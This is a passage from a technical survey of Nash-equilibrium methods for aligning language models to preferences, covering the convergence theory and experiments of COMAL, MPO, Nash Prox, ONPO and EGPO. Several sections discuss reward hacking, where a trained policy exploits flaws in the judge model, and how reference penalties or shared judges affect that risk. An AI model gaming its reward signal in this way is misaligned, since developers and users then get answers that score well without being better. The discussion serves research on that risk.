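For small τ, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/τ². With a large τ, the policy converges quickly but stays close to the reference. With the skewed reference and τ = 1, the model still gives response a in 89% of cases, although judges prefer b nine times out of ten when comparing the two. The gap is much smaller with the uniform reference because it happens to lie near the Nash policy. Even so, the equilibrium at τ = 1 has a slightly larger gap than the uniform reference's own 0.067.

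The bound covers the worst case, and the running example converges faster. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference and the largest permitted step size, a tenfold reduction near the equilibrium takes about 61 rounds, compared with 234 under the bound. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves a faster rate for a variant in which the opponent first makes its own best reply to the current policy. For that variant, the bound is about 32 rounds, each with two updates. Its rate depends on how far the margins are from being differences between scores, so it converges much faster when the preferences nearly fit a single ranking.

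INPO has this bias. When Liu and colleagues simulated it on the running example, it converged instead of spiralling outwards, but not to the Nash policy. If the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is also the reference and τ = 0.1, the limit is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45). This policy has a gap of 0.059, well below the starting policy's 0.28, but it still loses to c. Liu and colleagues object that such methods converge to a policy that wins less than half the time against some other policy.

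Experiments on real language models have used step sizes far larger than the theorem allows. INPO's published experiments used a step size of 200, but at their anchor strength the theorem requires at most 0.0033. The theorem therefore can't explain why the trained models behaved well.

The anchor still seemed to help in longer training. Liu and colleagues' 42-round experiment included two INPO runs, with anchor strengths of about 0.0007 and 0.0033. The best models from these runs beat the best model from iterated IPO, which has no fixed reference, in 55.3% and 51.8% of comparisons, respectively. Both runs began to get worse after about 30 rounds. Liu and colleagues suspect the models had converged or started to overfit. The run with the stronger anchor also used a smaller step size, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of τ.

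### Reasons to accept the bias

A gap in the original game is a defect only if the preferences that define the game are right. In practice, those preferences come from a judge trained on limited data. The reference model has usually been trained on far more text, and has learned much about grammar, facts and style that the comparisons barely test. If a response wins only because the judge made an error, a policy that loses to that response may be better.

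Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) defend penalties in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* by citing earlier findings that maximising observed preferences alone often leads to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the judge's flaws), less varied responses and made-up content.

At equilibrium, no response can be more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as under the reference, because margins lie between −½ and ½. At τ = 1 this limit is 2.7. At τ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so an exploit that the reference produces once in a million attempts can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. At τ = 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment, the limit is e¹²⁵, which rules out almost nothing. Penalties as weak as those in published experiments can't by themselves prevent a model from adopting a rare exploit, though ordinary gradient training may be slow to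 find it.

The penalty also preserves the reference's faults. In the skewed example, where we assume the judges are right and the reference is wrong, the penalty keeps the model giving a response that most people reject. The right τ therefore depends on whether the judge or the reference is more reliable for a given prompt, which a single value for all prompts can't reflect. Other methods avoid the bias by moving the reference during training or by using the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which Chen and colleagues present as an alternative to methods that depend on a penalty.

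### Learning from fewer comparisons

The convergence results above assume that the developer knows every win rate exactly. According to recent work, a penalty reduces the number of comparisons a developer needs when the preferences are unknown.

This work uses versions of regret that include the penalties. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the policies produced in training with the best fixed policy in hindsight, after penalising both for their distance from the reference. Lee and colleagues instead add up, over T rounds, how much the best challenger would gain against each policy in the penalised game.

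*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty and general preferences, regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, compared with √T in the best earlier result. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and the natural logarithm of T is about 9. The algorithm samples from the policy that looks best under the current preference estimate, without exploring alternatives. This works because every candidate for the best policy stays within a bounded ratio of the reference, so each candidate keeps sampling responses that another would favour.

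Lee and colleagues show that the improvement holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence. Such a penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Without one, an error of size ε in the estimated preferences can reduce the policy's performance by an amount proportional to ε. With one, the penalised objective is curved around its maximum, so the loss is only proportional to ε². Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t comparisons, so their squares shrink like 1/t. Summed over T rounds, the loss is then of order log T with the penalty, compared with √T without it.

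Their full bound has an extra logarithmic factor and assumes that a known list of features describes each response well enough to predict preferences. It is also proportional to 1/τ, so with a weak penalty the ordinary √T bound can be smaller for any realistic number of comparisons. For the KL penalty, the ratio that makes greedy sampling work can be as large as e^(1/τ), so the logarithmic rate may come with a very large constant at the penalty strengths developers use. These regrets also measure distance from the penalised equilibrium, so a developer with a strong penalty and a poor reference model can have low regret and still get a policy that loses most of its comparisons to a better response.

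## COMAL and MPO: updating the reference model

A fixed reference model makes the final policy converge, but usually not to a Nash policy of the original game. The proximal-point method, which dates from the 1970s, removes this bias by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. Game researchers have used versions of it to train strong players, including one for the board game Stratego. Liu and colleagues applied it to language models as COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm). The algorithm is "meta" because its inner step can be any method that solves the penalised game. Liu and colleagues use INPO.

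### Why the divergence never rises

Let ρ be the current reference, π the solution of the penalised game around it, and π* any Nash policy of the original game.

1. The solution is the best reply to itself, so ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) = (Mπ)(y)/τ − ln Z for every response y.
2. Average both sides under π. The left side becomes KL(π, ρ), and the margin term vanishes because π has zero margin against itself. Therefore −ln Z = KL(π, ρ).
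3. Average both sides under π* instead. The left side becomes KL(π*, ρ) − KL(π*, π), which is how much closer the solution is to π* than the reference was. The right side is π*'s margin over π, divided by τ, plus KL(π, ρ).
4. A Nash policy never has a negative margin, so the divergence from π* falls by at least KL(π, ρ).

The result holds for any positive anchor strength τ, because τ only divides a quantity that is never negative. A developer therefore does not need to shrink τ over time to remove the bias.

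Plain multiplicative weights replaces the reference after every step. Its formula is the same as in step 1, except that it uses Mρ, the margins against the old policy, instead of Mπ. Because these margins average zero under the old policy, ln Z is positive or zero, which causes the outward spiral. In the proximal-point method the margins average zero under the new policy instead, so ln Z is negative or zero.

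The table shows both procedures on the running example with a penalty weight of 0.1. One solves the penalised game exactly before replacing the reference, while the other takes a single exact step against the old policy with η = 10.

| Replacements | Penalised game solved (a, b, c) | KL divergence from Nash | Single step (a, b, c) | KL divergence from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.122 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.122 |
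| 1 | 0.27, 0.28, 0.45 | 0.021 | 0.04, 0.21, 0.75 | 0.603 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.89 | 1.137 |
| 3 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.68, 0.00, 0.32 | 1.879 |

Near the Nash policy, a single step multiplies the divergence by about 1 + 0.044η², while solving the penalised game with τ = 1/η divides it by the same number. Each replacement of the reference model therefore cuts the divergence by about 81% at τ = 0.1, but by only 4% at τ = 1. The choice of τ still affects speed, since a small τ makes each inner game slower to solve, but it no longer affects where the policy ends up.

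### How long to wait before replacing the reference

In their simulation of the running example, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference 200 times, with 25 inner steps before each replacement, a step size of 0.3 and τ = 0.1. COMAL converged to the Nash policy, unlike the other methods they tried.

Twenty-five steps are too few to solve the inner game accurately. Near its equilibrium, they remove only about three quarters of the divergence from it. In a linear approximation around the Nash policy, each block of 25 steps brings the model about 23% closer to that policy in KL divergence, compared with 81% for an exact solution of the inner game.

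The method fails with much shorter blocks. By the same approximation, the model still spirals outwards if the reference is replaced after ten or fewer steps, and eleven is the smallest number that gives convergence. The reference has to stay fixed long enough to pull the model inwards. The threshold depends on the game and the step size. Nobody knows the game or its Nash policy when training a language model, so a developer has to guess when to move the reference.

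### The conditions of the theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last iterate converges to a Nash policy of the original game if the algorithm solves each inner game exactly and some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce.

They relax the first condition in an appendix. Approximate solutions are enough if the error at replacement t, measured by KL divergence, is at most a constant divided by t⁴. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of inner steps, so that number only has to grow like log t. But the constant is roughly 10⁻²⁴ for the running example, and 25 inner steps come nowhere near that accuracy. The simulation converged anyway, so the requirement probably comes more from the proof technique than from the method.

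The condition on Nash policies is harder to defend. If we add a fourth response, d, to the running example, and d is gibberish that loses to each of the others 99% of the time, the Nash policy is still (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), with zero probability on d. A response that loses to one Nash policy has zero probability in every Nash policy, so a single such response is enough to break the condition. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, including gibberish, so we should expect the condition to fail for practically every prompt. It fails even in the simple case where one response beats all the others by majority. The only Nash policy then always gives that response, so the theorem covers only models that can produce no other.

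Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild, though it excludes the ordinary case. They point out that it is much weaker than one in earlier work, which bounded how far the log-probabilities of every policy in training could move from the reference.

The method can still work when the condition fails. Suppose there are two responses and judges prefer the first with probability 0.9. At τ = 0.1, each replacement multiplies the odds of the first response by e⁴, or about 55, so the model quickly approaches the Nash policy, which is to always give the first response. The four-step argument above also doesn't require a Nash policy with full support. As long as the starting model gives some probability to every response that π* uses, the argument shows that none of those probabilities shrinks to zero.

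A regret bound also holds when the reference is updated. Rearranging step 1 and summing over T replacements shows that a challenger whose KL divergence from the starting model is D beats the average of the T solutions by a margin of at most τD/T, compared with τD for a fixed reference. This bound applies to the average, while for the last iterate Liu and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate.

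*NashPG* (2025) applies the same scheme to games more generally. It proves that the divergence from every Nash equilibrium never increases and that the procedure's fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

### The 42-iteration experiment

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL in the same 42-iteration experiment as iterated IPO and INPO. They used Qwen2-1.5B, which they had first trained on example conversations, and took prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions. They split the prompts into six parts and used one per iteration, so the 42 iterations made seven passes through the prompts. In each iteration, the model generated five responses to every prompt. A preference model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, compared all the pairs, and then they trained Qwen2-1.5B on the best and worst responses. One iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs.

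Iterated IPO fell behind after the first pass, and its answers kept getting longer. INPO with the weaker anchor did better but made little progress between the second and fourth passes. COMAL was identical to this INPO run for the first two passes. At the start of the third, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model. They also raised the weight on the penalty for moving away from the current policy from 0.002 to 0.01, to make training more stable. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, and by then both INPO runs had begun to get worse.

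The table gives COMAL's win rates in per cent on the AlpacaEval prompts, first comparing each method's best version and then its last version.

| Opponent | Best versions | Last versions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| DPO, one round on all prompts | 70.6 | 67.8 |
| IPO, one round on all prompts | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Iterated IPO | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| INPO, stronger anchor | 55.2 | 58.4 |
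| INPO, weaker anchor | 51.3 | 56.8 |

With 805 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 51.3% against the closest rival could easily be due to chance. The lead over both INPO runs is clearer for the last versions, which suggests that COMAL's main advantage was deteriorating less. A developer who tests every version and keeps the best would gain less from COMAL. COMAL also beat the starting model slightly less often than INPO with the stronger anchor (74.5% against 77.0%), although it won their direct comparison.

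Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same judge to choose the training pairs and to decide these win rates, so that each method was measured on the game it was trained to play. A model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would therefore score just as well as one that learned to write better answers.

The experiment is a weak test of the proximal-point idea for two further reasons. First, the step size fell fivefold when the reference changed, and Liu and colleagues did not test either change alone. INPO with the stronger anchor does not separate the two effects, because it used the smaller steps from the beginning instead of switching to them after two passes. Second, iterated IPO had shown no sign of cycling, so COMAL's lead over it is not evidence that moving the reference stops cycling.

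### Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) reaches nearly the same method from a different starting point, magnetic mirror descent. This game-solving algorithm pulls the policy toward a "magnet", which here is the reference policy. The update is the same as INPO's except for a rescaled step size. The paper's method, MPO, moves the magnet to the current policy at regular intervals.

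Wang and colleagues claim a linear convergence rate for MPO, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but this rate applies only to each penalised game. For the original game, they prove that MPO with a KL penalty converges as the number of reference-model replacements goes to infinity, but they don't give a rate. An appendix bounds the duality gap by a constant times 1/√N after N replacements, but the proof uses Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence.

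MPO's convergence theorem requires only that the starting policy give every response some probability, so it would cover the prompts that COMAL's theorem leaves out. But the proof requires each replacement of the reference model to reduce the divergence by at least some fixed positive amount. If some responses tie, this can fail near policies that give some response zero probability.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem. To save memory, it freezes the opponent along with the reference and replaces both at the same time. If training fully solved the inner problem with both fixed, each replacement would be one plain multiplicative-weights step, as in the right-hand columns of the first table, and the convergence theorem would not apply.

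The results were still good. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts, then scored its answers with a "cost" model that they had not used in training. Lower scores mean safer answers.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
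| Without self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o preferred the final model to the starting model in 79.5% of comparisons and the starting model in 9.6%, with the rest ties. The gain over training without self-play agrees with the Nash-MD experiment, where a model trained only against its starting point also did worst.

Keeping the reference fixed throughout gave clearly worse results. This comparison is the closest to the theory, but a fixed reference also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and the starting model here was unsafe. A method that allows more movement should therefore do better whether or not it approaches a Nash policy.

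Another variant subtracted the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the training loss. The two versions are equivalent in theory, but after three rounds the variant reached a cost of only −4.81 on the first set of prompts, compared with −11.38 for the version that added the penalty to the loss. The variant also used a penalty weight ten times smaller, so the gap can't be attributed only to where the penalty was applied. Even so, implementation choices evidently matter at least as much as the theorem.

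The effect on general abilities was small. Four rounds on Llama 3 8B raised its average score over six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0. Instruction-following improved, while multi-step reasoning got slightly worse.

### Keeping the original reference as well

Replacing the reference removes some protection against a flawed judge. The limit on how much more likely a response can become, about 22,000 times at τ = 0.1, applies to each penalised game separately. After two replacements, the combined limit is 22,000 squared, or nearly 500 million, so even an exploit that starts with a one-in-a-million probability could become the policy's only response. COMAL and MPO are designed to find the exact Nash policy of whatever game the judge defines, including any errors in its judgments.

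*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original reference in place and adds a second one that moves. Each inner game penalizes moving away from the original model with weight τ and from the previous solution with weight τ/s, where the developer chooses s. The procedure converges to the equilibrium of the game with only the first penalty, so it keeps both the bias and the protection of a fixed reference.

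The second penalty is meant to keep training stable when the policy is a network rather than a table. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse ordinary self-play by gradient steps, which they show is equivalent to IPO with fresh comparisons at every step. Their proof that the last iterate converges requires a large enough τ, because the best reply keeps shifting as the model changes. They leave open whether the method itself needs a large τ or only the proof does, though in their simulations with a small τ the policy did not improve steadily. The second penalty adds regularisation to the inner game without changing the final target, which removes the restriction on τ.

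If the inner solutions are accurate, each replacement divides the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at least 1 + s/2. A larger s speeds up progress per replacement but makes the inner games harder to solve. At s = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 47 replacements. The full result, which includes sampling noise, also assumes that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best reply, up to an error for what the network cannot represent. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this assumption for tabular policies and for a restricted class of parametrised policies. This is closer to practice than most of the theory, but it does not prove the result for transformers.

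The practical version, Nash Prox, updates its reference without solving an inner game. The reference is a running average of the model's parameters, so it lags behind the current model. On simulated games with preferences that no single score could represent, Nash Prox came closer to the penalised equilibrium than Nash-MD, online IPO and online DPO.

Tiapkin and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and evaluated the results with a different 27-billion-parameter model. Nash Prox beat the starting model 94.3% of the time, online IPO 56.3% and online DPO 53.4%. The last two figures have a margin of error of 1.7 points at the 99.9% level, so prompt sampling does not explain Nash Prox's lead over those methods, although differences between training runs might. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its moving reference, so this result is better evidence for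 adding a second anchor than the COMAL experiment is for replacing the first. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of this test because sampling from its mixture of two models was too slow. They estimated that each configuration needed about a thousand GPU-hours.

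## Optimistic multiplicative weights: convergence without a penalty

Nash-MD and COMAL both stop the outward spiral with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs neither the penalty nor the reference model. It changes only the payoffs used in each update, by treating the previous round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's.

### The forecast step

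A policy's logits are its log-probabilities, up to a constant that rescaling removes. If θ(t) stands for the logits after t rounds, Chen and colleagues write one round as two lines:

θ(t+½) = θ(t) + η · Mπ(t−½)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · Mπ(t+½)

The first line produces a provisional policy, π(t+½), from the payoffs measured in the previous round. The developer then measures every response's payoff against that provisional policy. The second line applies the new payoffs to the policy from the start of the round and discards the provisional step. The first round has no earlier payoffs, so the first line uses payoffs against the starting policy. After that, each round needs only one new set of payoffs, the same as the plain update.

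In the running example with η = 1, the provisional policy in the first round is (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), the same policy the plain update produces. The payoffs against it are −0.088, −0.066 and 0.138. Updating the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with these payoffs gives (0.184, 0.470, 0.346). The KL divergence from the Nash policy falls from 0.1220 to 0.1175, whereas the plain update raises it to 0.1267.

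| Rounds | Policy (a, b, c) | Its duality gap | Its KL divergence from Nash | KL divergence with the plain update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.29, 0.16, 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.53, 0.21, 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.32, 0.21, 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The policy still circles the Nash policy, but the circles shrink. By round 100 the divergence is about 0.001, compared with 0.96 for the plain update. The duality gap rises slightly between rounds 10 and 20 even though the policy is getting closer to Nash. Chen and colleagues saw similar noise in the gap in their tests, so they analyse the KL divergence instead.

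### Why the spiral turns inwards

For small steps, each round changes the KL divergence from a full-support Nash policy by about ηm + η²V/2, where m and V are the mean and variance of the payoffs under the current policy. In the plain update, m is zero, so the divergence rises by about η²V/2. In the optimistic update, the payoffs are margins against the provisional policy, which beats the current policy by about ηV. This makes m about −ηV, so the divergence falls by about η²V/2.

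The inward movement is as large as the outward drift would have been. In the first round of the example, V is 0.0091, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.0045, which matches the exact figure.

The proximal-point method behind COMAL moves toward the Nash policy because it measures margins against the new policy, which the developer can find only by solving a whole penalised game. The optimistic update approximates the new policy with the provisional policy, which takes less computation to find. At η = 0.3, the step size in COMAL's simulation, the optimistic update is slower. Near the Nash policy, 25 optimistic rounds cut the divergence by about 9%, compared with about 23% for COMAL's block of 25 steps and a change of reference. At η = 1, the optimistic update cuts the divergence by 4.6% per round.

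Near the Nash policy of the running example, larger steps speed up convergence until the step size reaches about 2.4, where the divergence halves every round. Above about 2.8, the policy moves away from the Nash policy. At the step sizes of 100 or more that developers use, an exact optimistic update would be as unstable as a plain one.

### From convergence to a rate

Daskalakis and Panageas introduced the method for zero-sum games in 2018. They proved that the last iterate converges if the game has only one equilibrium, but gave no rate. In 2020 Wei and colleagues proved, under the same assumption, that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round after a burn-in phase. Chen and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues' upper bound on the length of this phase grows exponentially with ln K/δ, where K is the number of responses and δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

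Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with the assumption that at least one Nash policy has full support. The step size must be less than half the inverse of the largest margin, a limit of 1.25 in the running example. After the burn-in, the KL divergence shrinks exponentially, at a rate of order η²δ³ times a constant that depends on the game. The burn-in length grows as a power of 1/δ, at most the sixth power in most cases. In the running example, δ is 3/11, so 1/δ⁶ is about 2,400, compared with about 10 million for the exponential factor in the older bound. Chen and colleagues believe that neither their burn-in nor their rate is tight.

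Allowing several Nash policies matters for language because judges may be unable to tell two paraphrases apart. Any split of probability between them is then equally good, so the game has infinitely many Nash policies. Chen and colleagues also show that, with full support, the method can only converge to the Nash policy closest to its starting point in KL divergence, because the Nash policy closest to the current policy is the same after every round. The starting model therefore still determines which of the equally good policies the method can reach, even though no penalty ties the new model to it.

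Their experiments used artificial preference games, not a language model, because they lacked the computing resources. One set had 10 responses, with the policy stored as a table. The other had 100 responses, with the policy produced by a small three-layer network. They compared the method with five others, after searching for good settings on 100 random games:

- In the table experiments, the optimistic method's duality gap shrank exponentially on every game.
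- The methods with a fixed penalty levelled off at a gap set by the penalty weight, here 0.001.
- With the network, the optimistic method still did better than the others.
- SPPO, MPO and a third method, ONPO, all failed to converge. Each has to solve an inner optimisation problem in every round, and Chen and colleagues allowed ten gradient steps for it.

Chen and colleagues suspect that ten steps were too few, but those three methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the rest. The comparison is therefore better evidence about approximating the updates with limited compute than about the updates themselves. Most of the games also had a full-support Nash policy by construction, so the tests largely avoided games without one, which the theorem does not cover.

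### Games where convergence is very slow

In 2024 Cai and colleagues proved that no single rate holds for all games. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two options per player in which the last iterate is still a fixed distance from equilibrium, even when measured by the duality gap. They attribute this to the logits being a running total of past payoffs that never discounts old ones. A response that has lost for a long time therefore has to win for a long time before it becomes common again. If its probability has fallen to one in a billion, it needs to gain about 21 nats to recover, which takes about 200 rounds at η = 1 and a margin of 0.1.

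Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the slowness through the variance V. They prove that when the step size η is small enough, the KL divergence from a unique full-support equilibrium falls in every round by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4. If a policy gives one option 99.9% of the time, V is at most about 0.001, because the policy rarely gives any other option. The policy then makes almost no progress in each round, however far it is from equilibrium. Convergence is slowest when the equilibrium itself is close to always giving one option, because the path towards it keeps passing through regions where V is small.

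Their guaranteed rate contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with 1/δ. They also construct games with two options per player in which the divergence falls no faster than a bound of the same exponential form, so the dependence on δ can't be improved in general. This need not conflict with the polynomial burn-in of Chen and colleagues, because they fix the number of rounds first and then pick a game that converges slowly for that many rounds, which could all fall within the burn-in.

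These constructions are not preference games, because a preference game with only two responses cannot cycle, but three responses are enough for a similar effect. Suppose a beats c by a margin of 0.005, c beats b by 0.49, and b beats a by 0.005. The Nash policy is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). With η = 1, reducing the KL divergence tenfold near this policy takes about 94,000 rounds, compared with 49 in the running example.

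That slowness would hardly matter to a user. A model that always gave a would lose to b by only 0.005, so its duality gap would be 0.01. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove a similar contrast for games with two options per player and a full-support equilibrium. Starting from uniform policies, at least one of the first T rounds has a duality gap of order √(log T/T) or less, whatever δ is. No such guarantee is possible for KL divergence, because for any T there is a game in which all of the first T rounds stay at least 1/9 away from equilibrium. These results are more encouraging for a developer who wants a model that rarely loses than for one who wants it to settle on particular behaviour. But the duality-gap guarantee applies to the best round, not necessarily the last, and finding that round requires testing each policy against its strongest challenger.

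### What this means for language

The full-support condition of Chen and colleagues, like COMAL's, fails for practically every prompt because a language model can produce gibberish. Even without gibberish, the condition is unlikely to hold. If the margins among K responses are random, independent and equally likely to favour either side, the chance that a full-support Nash policy exists is 1/2^(K−1) when K is odd, which is one in four for three responses and one in 1,024 for eleven. When K is even, the chance is zero. Real preferences are more orderly, which makes full support even less likely, since any response that most people dislike rules it out.

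The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires a unique equilibrium, but not full support. Without full support, δ is the smallest nonzero probability in the equilibrium. The theorem therefore covers a prompt where one response beats every other by majority, although the forecast isn't needed there because plain multiplicative weights also converges.

Even when a full-support Nash policy exists, δ is at most 1/K. With 100 equally likely responses, 1/δ⁶ is a trillion. The bound is not useful in practice for whole responses from a language model.

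But convergence can be fast even when δ is small. Suppose each response in the running example were replaced with a million paraphrases that judges treat alike. The smallest probability in the Nash policy that weights all paraphrases equally would fall a millionfold, and the guaranteed burn-in would grow astronomically. Yet the total probability of each group would still follow the three-response update exactly, because paraphrases receive equal payoffs. The speed depends on how the Nash policy divides its probability among kinds of response that judges treat differently, not on how many wordings each kind has. Nobody has measured that division for real prompts. If it is typically something like 40–30–30, the optimistic update could be fast. If it is closer to 98–1–1, the update would be very slow, but always giving the most common kind of response would lose very little.

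These calculations assume exact payoffs. With sampled payoffs, the forecast adds no information about responses that the model has stopped giving.

### ONPO: the forecast in a language model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real models in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Their method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), comes from the group that developed INPO. Its exact update is the two lines above.

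In each round, the current model writes responses and a judge compares them. The developer then fits two models in turn to the same comparisons, using INPO's loss without the fixed reference. The first fit produces the base policy for the next round. The second starts from that base and produces the provisional policy, which writes the next round's responses. The forecast adds training time but requires no extra comparisons.

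Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks like 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play. The regret bound for optimistic methods adds a term that grows with the forecast error, which is the change in payoffs from one round to the next, and subtracts a term that grows with the change in the learner's own policy. In self-play, payoffs change only because the policy changes, so the subtracted term cancels the added one. A fixed reference penalty would add a term to the payoffs that prevents this cancellation, which is one reason ONPO has none.

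Zhang and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and from the version of Llama 3 8B used for INPO. They picked the training pairs with the same kind of tournament as for INPO. The table shows win rates in per cent, with AlpacaEval scores corrected for length.

| Method | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
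| Repeated DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

ONPO did best in three of the four columns, and its average over six academic benchmarks on Mistral was slightly above the starting model's (55.4 against 54.6). Zhang and colleagues say that the results align with their better bound on the duality gap, but the link is weak. The bound applies to the average policy, but they evaluated the last one. It also requires a step size of at most ½, and they used values between 67 and 200.

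A simpler possible explanation is that the provisional policy, which ONPO returns at the end, has taken one more step on the latest comparisons than INPO's final model would have. Zhang and colleagues do not report an INPO run with an extra pass over its last batch, which would test whether the forecast matters or only the additional training.

### EGPO: measuring twice

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use an older relative of the optimistic update. The extragradient method also takes a provisional step, but it measures fresh payoffs for that step instead of reusing old ones. EGPO combines this with a weak penalty for leaving a fixed reference:

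θ(t+½) = (1 − ητ) · θ(t) + ητ · θ_ref + η · Mπ(t)

θ(t+1) = (1 − ητ) · θ(t) + ητ · θ_ref + η · Mπ(t+½)

Each round of EGPO needs two sets of payoffs, one against the current policy and one against the provisional policy. The last iterate's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium provably shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round, where the step size η can be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1) and K is the number of responses. With three responses and τ = 0.01, a tenfold reduction in the divergence takes about 1,600 rounds under this bound, compared with 23,000 under the bound for plain multiplicative weights in the same penalised game. But with 1,000 responses, EGPO's bound rises to about 460,000 rounds, while the bound for plain multiplicative weights stays the same because it does not depend on K.

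The developer can make the bias of the penalised game as small as desired by choosing a small τ at the start. To reach a duality gap of ε in the original game, Zhou and colleagues start from a uniform reference and set τ to ε/(4 ln K). The number of rounds needed then grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and in proportion to K because the step size is limited.

Unlike most of the theory, their analysis allows for noisy payoffs. Noise doesn't change the speed of convergence, but it adds a constant error of at most 4σ² · ln(3K)/τ, where σ² measures the noise in each payoff. With three responses and τ = 0.1, a developer would need to average about 2,200 comparisons per payoff to reduce this bound to 0.01. Weaker penalties therefore require more data per round as well as more rounds.

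EGPO also avoids the inner optimisation problem. Zhou and colleagues show that for a policy stored as a table, one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss exactly reproduces each line of the update if the pairs of responses are sampled uniformly. Uniform sampling lets the model learn rare good responses as fast as common ones, but almost all uniformly sampled strings of tokens are gibberish. In practice, they sampled from the current model at a high temperature, choosing only from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

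They trained Gemma 2 2B for ten passes through a set of safety prompts. A second copy, trained on human preference data, served as the judge and defined the true preferences. They kept the two best versions from each method, and the ranges in the table cover all four pairings.

| Method | Best win rate against the reference model (%) | EGPO's win rate against it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised multiplicative weights | 72.8 | 56.4–57.9 |
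| Nash-MD, with the new IPO loss | 72.9 | 53.3–56.0 |
| Nash-MD, original version | 55.2 | 73.6–74.2 |
| MPO | 71.9 | 50.6–53.1 |
| EGPO | 77.4 | – |

EGPO beat every other method, although its lead over MPO was small. Changing the loss made a bigger difference than the extragradient step. The two versions of Nash-MD are designed to make the same update, but the one with the new loss won 70% to 71% of comparisons with the original. The same judge provided the training signal, selected the versions and decided the results, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer EGPO's answers.

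Zhou and colleagues also report that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the reference model than Nash-MD did. Both still beat the reference model, however, so the three models have a consistent order and the preferences don't form a cycle. Averaging over many prompts can produce these win rates even if a single score explains the preferences on every prompt.

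### Bounded regret and the last policy

Two papers from September 2026 give sharper results on the regret of optimistic Hedge, another name for optimistic multiplicative weights. They cover games with any number of players, where one player's gain need not be another's loss.

The best earlier regret bound for this method, from 2021, was of order n · log K · (log T)⁴ for n players with K options each over T rounds. Leaving constants aside, (log T)⁴ exceeds √T until T reaches about 200 billion, so the improvement over the classical √T bound was mostly theoretical. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) reduces the bound to order √n · log K · log T, with a constant step size that depends on the planned number of rounds. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that, with a small enough constant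 step size, each player's regret stays below a fixed amount however long play continues. That amount and the required step size depend on the numbers of players and options, but the proof gives no explicit value for either.

The new results add little for one model playing a preference game against itself, because the duality gap of the average policy is twice the regret divided by T, so ONPO's 1/T bound already means that regret is bounded. They matter more when several policies train against each other with different judges, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. In these games, low regret brings the average of joint play toward a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over everyone's choices in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed response.

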